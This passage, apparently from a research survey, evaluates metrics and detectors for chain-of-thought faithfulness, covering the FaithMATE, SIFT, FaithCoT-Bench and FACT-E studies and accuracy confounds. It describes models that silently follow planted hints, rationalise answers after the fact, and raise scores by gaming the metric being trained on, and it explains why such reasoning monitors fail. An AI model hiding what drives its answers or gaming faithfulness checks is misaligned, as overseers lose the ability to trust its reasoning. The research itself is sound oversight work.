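Zaman and Srivastava ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They usually made the edit by adding a sentence to the prompt that stated the new fact, a technique called in-context editing. They also supplied the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited fact.

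They tested CC-SHAP, a form of simulatability, and continuous versions of Lanham and colleagues' four tests. If $p(y \mid x, \varepsilon)$ is the probability of the answer with the explanation in place and $\varepsilon'$ is the damaged explanation, the continuous score is the drop

$$p(y \mid x, \varepsilon) - p(y \mid x, \varepsilon').$$

Paraphrasing a faithful explanation should cause no drop, so the score for paraphrasing is one minus this amount. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma.

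| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability, post-hoc | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
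| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

Filler tokens, which replaces the reasoning with dots, did best overall. It won 29 of its 32 comparisons with the other chain-of-thought metrics, and it was the only metric to score significantly above 0.5, the chance level, on every task with both models. Early answering came second with 18 wins. Many of the other scores are close to chance.

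The simulatability metric tested here has a small model predict the answer to the question being explained. Both explanations in a pair support that answer, so the metric nearly always ties and scores near 0.50. These scores are therefore little evidence about the normalized simulatability gain discussed earlier, which uses predictions about other questions, where "she is a lawyer" and "she is a researcher" would have different consequences.

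The filler tokens metric succeeds by preferring whichever explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer. Both explanations in a pair go to the same model with the same question, so the two inputs are almost identical once dots replace the explanations. The second term of the score is then nearly the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced every explanation with the same three-symbol string, which makes the cancellation exact, diagnosticity rose on three of the four tasks and held steady on object counting. A metric without the dots would therefore do just as well here, because a model told "Rihanna is a lawyer" is more confident in its answer after reading an explanation that agrees with that statement.

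Diagnosticity checks only which of the two explanations in a pair scores higher. A metric that gives them 0.51 and 0.50 gets the same credit as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. High diagnosticity is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.4 means the same thing on two questions or for two models, though people usually want that when they compare models.

Causal Diagnosticity also can't test every metric. The metric must be able to grade an explanation supplied from outside, and it must give a score for each individual case. The counterfactual test fails the first condition because the model must write a new explanation after each edit. Metrics that measure a correlation over a whole dataset, such as the CCT, fail the second.

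### Continuous against binary scores

The same benchmark provides the most direct evidence on whether continuous scores are better than binary ones. Zaman and Srivastava ran both versions of the four damage tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell shows the binary score, then the continuous score.

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
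| Filler tokens | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.45 |
| Average | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.54 |

The continuous versions did better on average on all four tasks, and in 12 of the 16 individual comparisons. Three of the four exceptions involve paraphrasing. One possible reason is that the continuous paraphrasing score penalises explanations for which the answer's probability is already high before rewording. If rewording moves that probability from 95% to 93% for the faithful explanation and from 70% to 72% for the unfaithful one, the scores are 0.98 and 1.02, so the unfaithful explanation scores higher because of a trivial fluctuation.

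The binary versions do worse mostly because of ties. Replacing either explanation with dots usually has the same effect on the top answer, so both explanations get the same score and the metric gets half a point. In an earlier draft, Zaman and Srivastava gave no credit for ties, which pushed many binary scores close to zero and made the advantage of the continuous versions look far larger than in the published version.

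This also explains why the result doesn't contradict Siegel and colleagues' finding that probabilities added little to their correlation. They averaged over thousands of insertions, and at that scale yes-or-no outcomes lose little information. Someone choosing between two explanations of a single answer needs the finer scale that probabilities provide.

The finer scale also picks up changes unrelated to faithfulness. Early answering originally kept the first third of an explanation's characters, which often cut it off mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava trimmed explanations to grammatical text instead, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on every task except Analogy, so part of the original gap came from how each model handles broken text. With filler tokens, the amount of filler affected the results, but the choice of symbol (dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks)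 made little difference.

The earlier draft compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend in diagnosticity as size increased. The diagnosticity of the filler tokens metric rose slightly on FactCheck and fell on object counting, while that of the paraphrasing metric rose on both tasks and fell on Analogy.

### Does editing fix what the model reasons from?

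All of these scores assume that the edited model answers from the edited fact. On FactCheck, the answer is some evidence of this, because an unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer. On the other three tasks, edited and unedited models would give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show whether a model used the edited fact.

Zaman and Srivastava therefore checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. On FactCheck it nearly always was. On Analogy it was less than half the time, probably because the edits contradict well-known facts about capital cities, and they call their Analogy results unreliable. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 with Gemma comes from this task. If the model still treated Paris as the capital, the labels could be reversed, and CC-SHAP could have scored well by preferring the wrong explanations.

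For in-context edits, the check is weaker than it seems, because a model assigns higher probability to words that have just appeared in its prompt. Niu and colleagues showed this effect with irrelevant words. An explanation that repeats the inserted sentence therefore becomes more predictable whether or not the model reasons from that sentence.

Editing the weights avoids that problem but creates others. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which changes selected weights to store a new fact. On Qwen, it made the edits more successful on Analogy and object counting but cut their success on FactCheck by nearly half. Diagnosticity differed significantly between the two editing methods only on FactCheck. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues found that switching off a common subset of the edited weights reversed over 70% of edits they had not used to find that subset.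 The old fact apparently survives in many edited models and may still influence their answers. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) calls the success of model editing illusory.

It is also unclear which editing method would be safest, since Pohl, Ploner and Akbik show in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that the ranking of methods changes with the measure of success. FactCheck is the most trustworthy of the four tasks for now, but its explanations are single sentences about single facts. A metric that distinguishes "lawyer" from "researcher" has not yet been shown to work on a page of reasoning with a hidden motive.

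### Raising one score and watching the others

Another way to study metrics without the true reasoning is to train a model to do well on one of them and see what happens to the rest. If all the metrics were noisy measurements of a single quantity, an improvement in that quantity should raise them together. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, from May 2026, does this with a framework called FaithMATE:

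1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question.
2. One metric scores them, and the framework keeps the best and the worst.
3. The model trains either on the best chain alone or on the contrast between the two.
4. All six metrics score the trained model's new chains.

The six metrics are CC-SHAP, continuous versions of the four damage tests, and the graded form of FUR, below called the unlearning score. The experiments used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

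| Metric used for training | Metric used for evaluation | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| A damage test | Unlearning score | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning score | A damage test or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| A damage test | A different damage test | 96 of 144 (67%) |

The paper concludes that the unlearning score is the more reliable training target because its gains transfer more consistently. The counts hardly support this, since 85% and 83% are nearly the same and the second row leaves out a poorly performing training run that the first row includes. The size of the transfer did vary more among the damage tests, though. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score about 79% as much as training on that score directly, while training on early answering raised it about 23% as much.

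The clearest failure is that training on the adding mistakes metric worsened the paraphrasing metric in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because adding mistakes rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning is altered, while paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer. A model can improve on the first metric by changing its answer after any edit to the text. Adding together the weight changes from two separately trained models produced the same conflict on a larger scale. For Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, combining the models trained on early answering and filler tokens raised the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, but the average drop after paraphrasing, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

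The successful transfers are weaker evidence than they seem that the metrics measure a single quantity. Early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens all subtract something from the probability of the answer with the reasoning intact. If training raised that probability from 80% to 85% and changed nothing else, all three scores would rise by 0.05, which is more than the average gains of 0.01 to 0.02 in these experiments. The examples fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen chose "a spa trip" as a good strategy for health while arguing that it might not improve health. After training, its reasoning supported its choice, and the paper attributes most of the shared gains to better agreement between reasoning and answer. The rise in the unlearning score is more informative because that score doesn't include the probability of the answer with the reasoning intact.

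Failed transfers also don't rule out that the metrics measure a single quantity. Training on a metric increases whatever it rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, so one decent measure can improve while another measure of the same thing doesn't. The experiments do show that a developer who trains on one of these scores and reports an improvement in it can't assume that another would have improved.

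### Keeping the verdict when only the surface changes

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tests detectors, which are programs that classify a chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. A good detector's classification should stay the same after changes that don't affect faithfulness, such as rewording or translating the reasoning, but flip when a change alters whether the reasoning is faithful, such as planting a decisive cue that the reasoning omits.

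The first requirement gives the invariance-violation rate (IVR), the share of harmless changes that flip the verdict. The second gives alteration sensitivity (AS), the share of real changes to which the detector responds correctly. The combined score is

$$\text{MFS} = \kappa \cdot \frac{2(1 - \text{IVR})\,\text{AS}}{(1 - \text{IVR}) + \text{AS}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of cases on which the detector gives a verdict at all. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. A detector that calls everything faithful never violates invariance, but its sensitivity is zero and so is its score.

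Mohammad and colleagues compared five existing kinds of detector with their own, also called SIFT, which uses the model's internal states and is trained to ignore harmless changes. They tested two models on 750 questions in 10 conditions, which gave 14,996 usable reasoning chains. SIFT flipped its verdict after about 10% of harmless changes, compared with roughly 25% to 34% for the others. Its sensitivity was 0.76, but it gave no verdict on 51% of the chains.

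The preprint gives SIFT a combined score of 0.72 and the best rival 0.67. That can't be right under its own formula, because the score can never exceed $\kappa$, which is 0.49 for SIFT. Putting the published rates into the formula gives

$$0.49 \times \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.76}{0.90 + 0.76} \approx 0.40,$$

while the best rival, which never abstains, would get 0.73. Even on the published figures, Mohammad and colleagues don't claim that SIFT is broadly superior. Averaging several differently seeded copies of the rival brought it to within 0.01, and the two were statistically indistinguishable when both abstained equally often.

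Another headline claim is that random seeds, rather than changes to the text, cause over 80% of the detectors' instability. The published breakdown supports this for only one of the six detectors, where the seed accounts for 0.232 of the 0.282 violation rate. For the other five, the seed accounts for about 30% or less.

The finding that detectors do worse outside familiar conditions is more convincing, because it held for every detector. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one. It resembles diagnosticity without matched pairs. The detector based on editing the reasoning had the best result on familiar data, 0.85, but fell to 0.57 when the language changed between English and Turkish. Another fell from 0.77 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

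A proof in the preprint shows why good ranking doesn't ensure a stable verdict. If a detector's scores follow a bell curve centred on its threshold, and an irrelevant change, such as in length, moves each score by half a standard deviation in a random direction, about 19% of verdicts will flip, however well the detector ranks chains overall. Many of those flips may be tiny movements across the threshold, and a continuous score would show how small they are.

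The test still requires knowing which changes preserve faithfulness. Mohammad and colleagues get their labels by planting cues and by having people audit the chains. The auditors mostly agreed with one another, but they could not see what produced the answers. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that a change might alter the underlying computation while keeping the label. One change they treat as harmless is switching to another family of models. As with the Berlin and London models, that can change which explanations are faithful, so a detector that changes its verdict after the switch might be correct.

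## How faithfulness scores relate to accuracy

A faithfulness score can rise or fall simply because a model gets more answers right. The first well-known result on faithfulness and model size turned out to have this problem.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters gave the same answers with and without their written reasoning. They treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model didn't need the reasoning. Answers matched less often as models grew to 13 billion parameters, which suggested more faithful reasoning, but matched more often again beyond that size. Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models in a middle range of ability on a task seem to reason faithfully. If so, a hospital that chose the most accurate model might get less faithful explanations.

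### The replication

Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 on the same eight multiple-choice datasets. Because the original models were proprietary, they used three open model families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion). Let $U$ be the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.

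The pattern was similar, but the turning point was at a different model size. Agreement among the Pythia models was lowest at about 1 billion parameters, while among the Llama 2 models it generally rose with size, starting from the smallest. The results for two models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, show why the score is hard to interpret.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer | Same answer when the options change order between runs |
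|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 22.8% | 22.8% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.4% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |

Pythia's perfect agreement comes from repeatedly picking the same letter. It scored 100% without reasoning on this version of TruthfulQA, where the correct answer is always A. Llama's answers agree mainly because it's usually right both times.

To correct for models' preferences for particular letters, Bentham and colleagues gave each model the questions twice without reasoning, shuffling the options the second time. Let $N$ be the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter both times. The normalized score is $U/N$. A model that always picks A has $U = N = 1$, so it scores 1. With four options, a model that answers by content and has no favourite letter picks the same letter after a random shuffle about a quarter of the time, so its score is about $4U$, which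 can be well above 1.

Accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the scores before this correction ($R^2 = 0.025$) and 74% after it. Changing the order of the options between the direct and the reasoned answer, instead of applying the correction, gave a figure of 86%. The raw score had hidden the relationship because it was high both for weak models that favored particular answer letters and for strong models that chose the right answers.

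### Agreement without any reasoning

Simple arithmetic produces much of this relationship. Suppose a question has four options and a model answers it twice, independently, with probability $a$ of being right each time. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, the two answers agree with probability

$$a^2 + 3\left(\frac{1-a}{3}\right)^2 = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{3}.$$

| Accuracy | Chance that the two answers agree |
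|---|---|
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 52% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% |

A model would get these figures whether it based its second answer entirely on its written reasoning or ignored that reasoning. In either case, the 90% model would score as far less faithful than the 50% model.

Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to measure faithfulness. They don't rule out a real decline in dependence on written steps, since larger models may store in their weights some of the information that smaller models have to write down. They suggest checking this by altering the weights, as FUR later did.

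### What accuracy should do to a valid score

A correlation with accuracy doesn't by itself make a faithfulness score invalid. Describing one's own behaviour takes some skill, and a very small model may be unable to write a coherent account of anything. If so, faithfulness scores should rise with ability, and perhaps level off once models can write well enough to explain themselves.

Scores for dependence on written reasoning could instead fall as accuracy rises. A more capable model can solve more problems without writing anything down, so its dependence on a fixed set of questions should decrease, then rise again when the questions get harder.

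Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a model can explain a mistake faithfully and a correct answer unfaithfully, so all four combinations of faithfulness and correctness should occur. The two may still be correlated, since hard questions might cause both mistakes and unfaithful explanations.

These expectations are compatible because the first is about explanatory faithfulness, the second is about causal faithfulness, and the third is only that neither is the same as accuracy. The direction of a metric's correlation with accuracy therefore can't validate the metric. A metric is more clearly suspect if accuracy alone would reproduce its scores, as with the same-answer test.

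### Trends across models

The broadest evidence that faithfulness rises with accuracy comes from Siegel and colleagues, who tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Every faithfulness metric they used rose with task accuracy, and larger models within a family did better. Accuracy was most strongly associated with F-AUROC, which measures how well explanations separate influential words from uninfluential ones. Siegel and colleagues suggest that faithfulness might keep improving as models scale, without special training for it.

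None of these metrics uses the answer key, so the arithmetic of agreement doesn't explain the trend. More capable models are usually better at following instructions, which might explain part of it. F-AUROC combines explanations at five requested levels of detail, and a model that follows those requests can score higher than one that ignores them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlational metrics also rose, and they only average over the levels of detail.

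Mayne and colleagues found a less regular pattern with Normalized Simulatability Gain, the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes. The score rose with each increase in size across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size among the Gemma 3 models, but it showed no clear trend among the proprietary GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. More reasoning effort helped little. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that greater size stops improving explanations once models reach a modest level of ability.

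That would reconcile much of the evidence, since many models in the larger study were small. Some disagreement would remain, because Siegel and colleagues report the rise within each model family they tested. The tasks also differ, since one study inserts adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions and the other compares records of patients, employees and customers. Size may not be the main cause either. Mayne and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of saved versions of one model, Olmo 3, and found signs that faithfulness improves during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

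The graph-based scores of Liu and colleagues were not consistently related to whether an answer was correct. This is compatible with the definition of faithfulness, but it's weak evidence that the scores measure faithfulness, because random numbers would also be unrelated to correctness.

### Human labels for individual chains

Comparing models can't show whether the explanation for a particular correct answer is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought individually for faithfulness. The chains came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered questions on logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and advanced biology.

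The experts looked for two kinds of failure. In post-hoc reasoning, the text justifies an answer the model had already reached. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but don't connect to the question or the answer. The experts labelled the chains separately, discussed the ones they disagreed on or were unsure about, and discarded those they couldn't resolve. The resulting counts were as follows.

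| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Faithful and unfaithful explanations are both common for right and wrong answers, so a right answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. But in these data, wrong answers were more than twice as likely as right ones to have unfaithful reasoning.

Shen and colleagues also cite the AQuA algebra problems, where Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but had a higher share of unfaithful chains (26.0% against 22.0%). The released data average about 85 chains per model and domain. At that size, a difference of four percentage points is only three or four chains, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the table.

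A deeper problem with the labels is that the experts could read the text but couldn't observe what produced the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, in about 24% of cases. But a model may carry out a step internally without writing it down, or write a complete derivation that it never used. Breaks in logic also count as unfaithful under the second category, and they make wrong answers more likely, so some of the association between faithfulness and accuracy may come from the labelling rules.

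The experts' labels reflect more than errors. Shen and colleagues tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, including one language-model judge that looks for mistakes in individual steps and another that assesses the faithfulness of the whole chain. The whole-chain judge matched the experts better in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and domain. If the experts had mostly been marking mistakes, the step-level judge should have matched them better.

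### Detection when the model is wrong

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, asked how much these detectors learn beyond whether the answer is right. They analysed 1,303 labelled chains from the released version of the benchmark, whose counts differ from the published ones. Unfaithfulness is more strongly associated with wrong answers in the released version, where 69% of unfaithful chains end in a wrong answer, compared with 52% in the published counts. In the released version, 45% of wrong answers and 14% of right answers have unfaithful reasoning.

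They first treated a wrong answer as the only evidence of unfaithfulness. This isn't a usable detector, because it needs the answer key, but it provides a baseline. Its AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, follows from the counts. Wrong answers make up 69% of the unfaithful chains and 29% of the faithful ones, so

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac{1 + 0.69 - 0.29}{2} = 0.70.$$

The algorithmic signals included the number of steps, the structure of the argument and whether each step follows from the earlier text. None of them clearly beat this baseline. A prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, did beat it without seeing the answer key.

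Angdembay and colleagues then separated right answers from wrong ones. The table includes a continuous step-removal score, which averages the change in the answer's probability when each step disappears:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(y \mid r) - P(y \mid r \text{ without step } i)\right|,$$

where $r$ is the reasoning, $T$ its number of steps and $y$ the model's answer. A higher value is meant to indicate faithfulness. The score was available only for the two open models, so its row covers about half of the chains.

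| Signal | All chains (AUROC) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.50 by definition | 0.50 by definition |
| Language-model judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Among wrong answers, no algorithmic signal did detectably better than chance, so these signals would have been little help in identifying which mistakes had faithful explanations. Modest effects are still possible because the intervals are wide, reaching almost 0.60 for the step-removal score with its direction reversed. The judge still worked on wrong answers, but less well.

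The step-removal score did worse than chance overall because it gave unfaithful chains higher scores than faithful ones. Right answers with faithful reasoning had the lowest average score, 0.23, while right answers with post-hoc reasoning had the highest, 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem will fill in a missing step and reach the same answer. A model that can't solve it may depend more on the text, even when the text rationalizes an answer the model got some other way. The score could then measure dependence correctly but still be a poor guide to whether the explanation is accurate.

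Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts probably knew which answers were right, which may have influenced their labels. They point out that the gap between right and wrong answers remains when they use the benchmark's simple faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of its four categories. This does little to rule out that influence, because the same experts supplied both sets of labels.

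A better check uses no human labels. The researchers took questions that Llama and Qwen had answered wrongly, suggested the correct answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. They compared the reasoning chains from these cases with chains from questions the model had solved unaided, so every chain ended in a correct answer. The step-removal score again tended to rate the chains that followed a suggestion as more faithful than the unaided ones, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen.

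Even this check is inconclusive. When the models retried the problems they had missed, without the suggestion, they solved 59% of them, so some of the switches may have been luck. The comparison chains also came from easier questions, on which a model should be better at replacing a missing step.

The models' internal states may contain further information about faithfulness. For Llama's wrong answers, a simple classifier trained on Llama's internal states separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning chains with an AUROC of 0.67 on held-out data. The same approach gave an AUROC of 0.55 for Qwen, which was not statistically significant.

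### Multiplying faithfulness by correctness

Some scores combine the two properties deliberately. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, want to choose the best of several chains of thought, so they multiply a score for the reasoning by a score for the answer:

$$R = F \times C.$$

Computing $F$ involves splitting a chain at some point and having a language model write a new continuation with a deliberate error. In one example, a right triangle has a side of length 7 opposite angle $D$, and $\sin D = 0.7$. The original continuation gives a hypotenuse of 10 and a remaining side of $\sqrt{51}$. The altered one divides by the wrong side and gives the remaining side as 10. The language model then chooses the continuation that follows better from the opening. $F$ is the share of these comparisons, over different splits and types of error, in which it chooses the original. Since a language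 model wrote both continuations, a general preference for its own writing should largely cancel out.

To compute $C$, the language model judges several times whether the chain leads to the correct answer. $C$ is its average confidence, with each "no" counted as zero. The model doesn't see an answer key, so $C$ measures its confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer rather than actual correctness.

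Sun and colleagues report that choosing chains by $R$ improves accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions. The product $R$ suits this purpose because someone choosing a solution wants both valid steps and a right answer. $R$ doesn't measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because $F$ measures whether the steps are valid and connected, and the comparison doesn't test whether the model used them.

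In the earlier example, a model multiplies two numbers wrongly and bases its answer on the product it wrote down. Its explanation is faithful, but a good judge would put $C$ near zero, and $R$ would be near zero too. A model that recalls the right answer and adds a textbook derivation would score close to 1. A developer looking for the cause of a mistake would need the first model's explanation, but the method discards any chain with $C = 0$.

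The product also doesn't show which factor changed. If $F$ stays at 0.5 while $C$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, $R$ rises from 0.30 to 0.45 with no improvement in the reasoning. A judge choosing at random would produce an $F$ of 0.5, so the score for an uninformative comparison is $0.5C$, which depends on believed accuracy. The theoretical definition of $F$ avoids this because it uses a difference in confidence that is zero when the error has no effect, but the practical estimate replaces that difference with a win rate. Reporting $F$ and $C$ separately would take no extra work and would at least show where a change came from.

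### Separating the two

Reporting scores separately for right and wrong answers removes the simplest confound. Suppose two models both have unfaithful reasoning in 14% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones, as in the released benchmark data. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, their overall rates are

$$0.9 \times 14\% + 0.1 \times 45\% \approx 17\%, \qquad 0.5 \times 14\% + 0.5 \times 45\% \approx 30\%.$$

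The first model looks much more faithful, although neither model explains its right answers or its mistakes better than the other. Separating right answers from mistakes still leaves some difference in difficulty, because a stronger model's right answers include harder questions. Comparing the models on questions that both got right would reduce this difference.

Pooling answers from different models can produce a correlation between correctness and faithfulness that doesn't exist within any one model. Suppose one model has 60% accuracy and an average faithfulness score of 0.4, while another has 90% accuracy and an average score of 0.6. Their pooled answers will show a positive correlation even if each model's average faithfulness score is the same for its right and wrong answers. A study should therefore report the relationship for each model separately. A stricter design would sample the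 same model many times on the same question and compare its right attempts with its wrong ones, which also holds the question's difficulty fixed.

Finally, researchers can calculate the score that accuracy alone would produce. For the same-answer test, let $a$ be the accuracy without reasoning and $b$ the accuracy with it. With four options and the earlier assumptions, expected agreement is

$$E = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3},$$

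and $(U-E)/(1-E)$ gives the observed excess as a share of the largest possible excess. The table applies this to the Llama 2 results that Bentham and colleagues published for the six datasets that normally have four options. Each cell gives the figures for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models in that order.

| Dataset | Same answer | Excess over the accuracy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 76%, 83%, 92% | 0.44, 0.42, 0.46 |
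| ARC-Challenge | 67%, 71%, 76% | 0.45, 0.46, 0.40 |
| OpenBookQA | 62%, 67%, 74% | 0.37, 0.40, 0.38 |
| HellaSwag | 55%, 60%, 69% | 0.34, 0.36, 0.40 |
| LogiQA | 52%, 52%, 58% | 0.35, 0.34, 0.41 |
| MMLU | 59%, 63%, 57% | 0.38, 0.42, 0.27 |

Raw agreement is higher for the largest model than for the smallest on five of the six datasets, by 6 to 16 percentage points. After the correction, the differences are mostly small and don't all go in the same direction. Accuracy therefore accounts for much of the apparent loss of faithfulness in the Llama 2 family. A modest trend may remain in some cases. On ARC-Easy with the options in a different order for each run, which removes the effect of a model favoring certain answer letters, the corrected figures rise with model size from 0.26 to 0.28 to 0.34.

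The baseline treats every question as equally hard, so the remaining excess doesn't measure unfaithfulness either. A model that knows half of the answers for certain and guesses the rest at random would have an accuracy of 62.5%, and two of its runs would agree 62.5% of the time, while the formula predicts 44%. The excess would be 0.33, close to several values in the table, even though written reasoning plays no part in it. A better baseline would have the model answer each question twice without reasoning, using the same random sampling. If its reasoned answers match its direct answers as often as the direct answers match each other, the agreement shows no effect of the reasoning beyond chance variation. Lower agreement would be evidence that the reasoning changed some answers.
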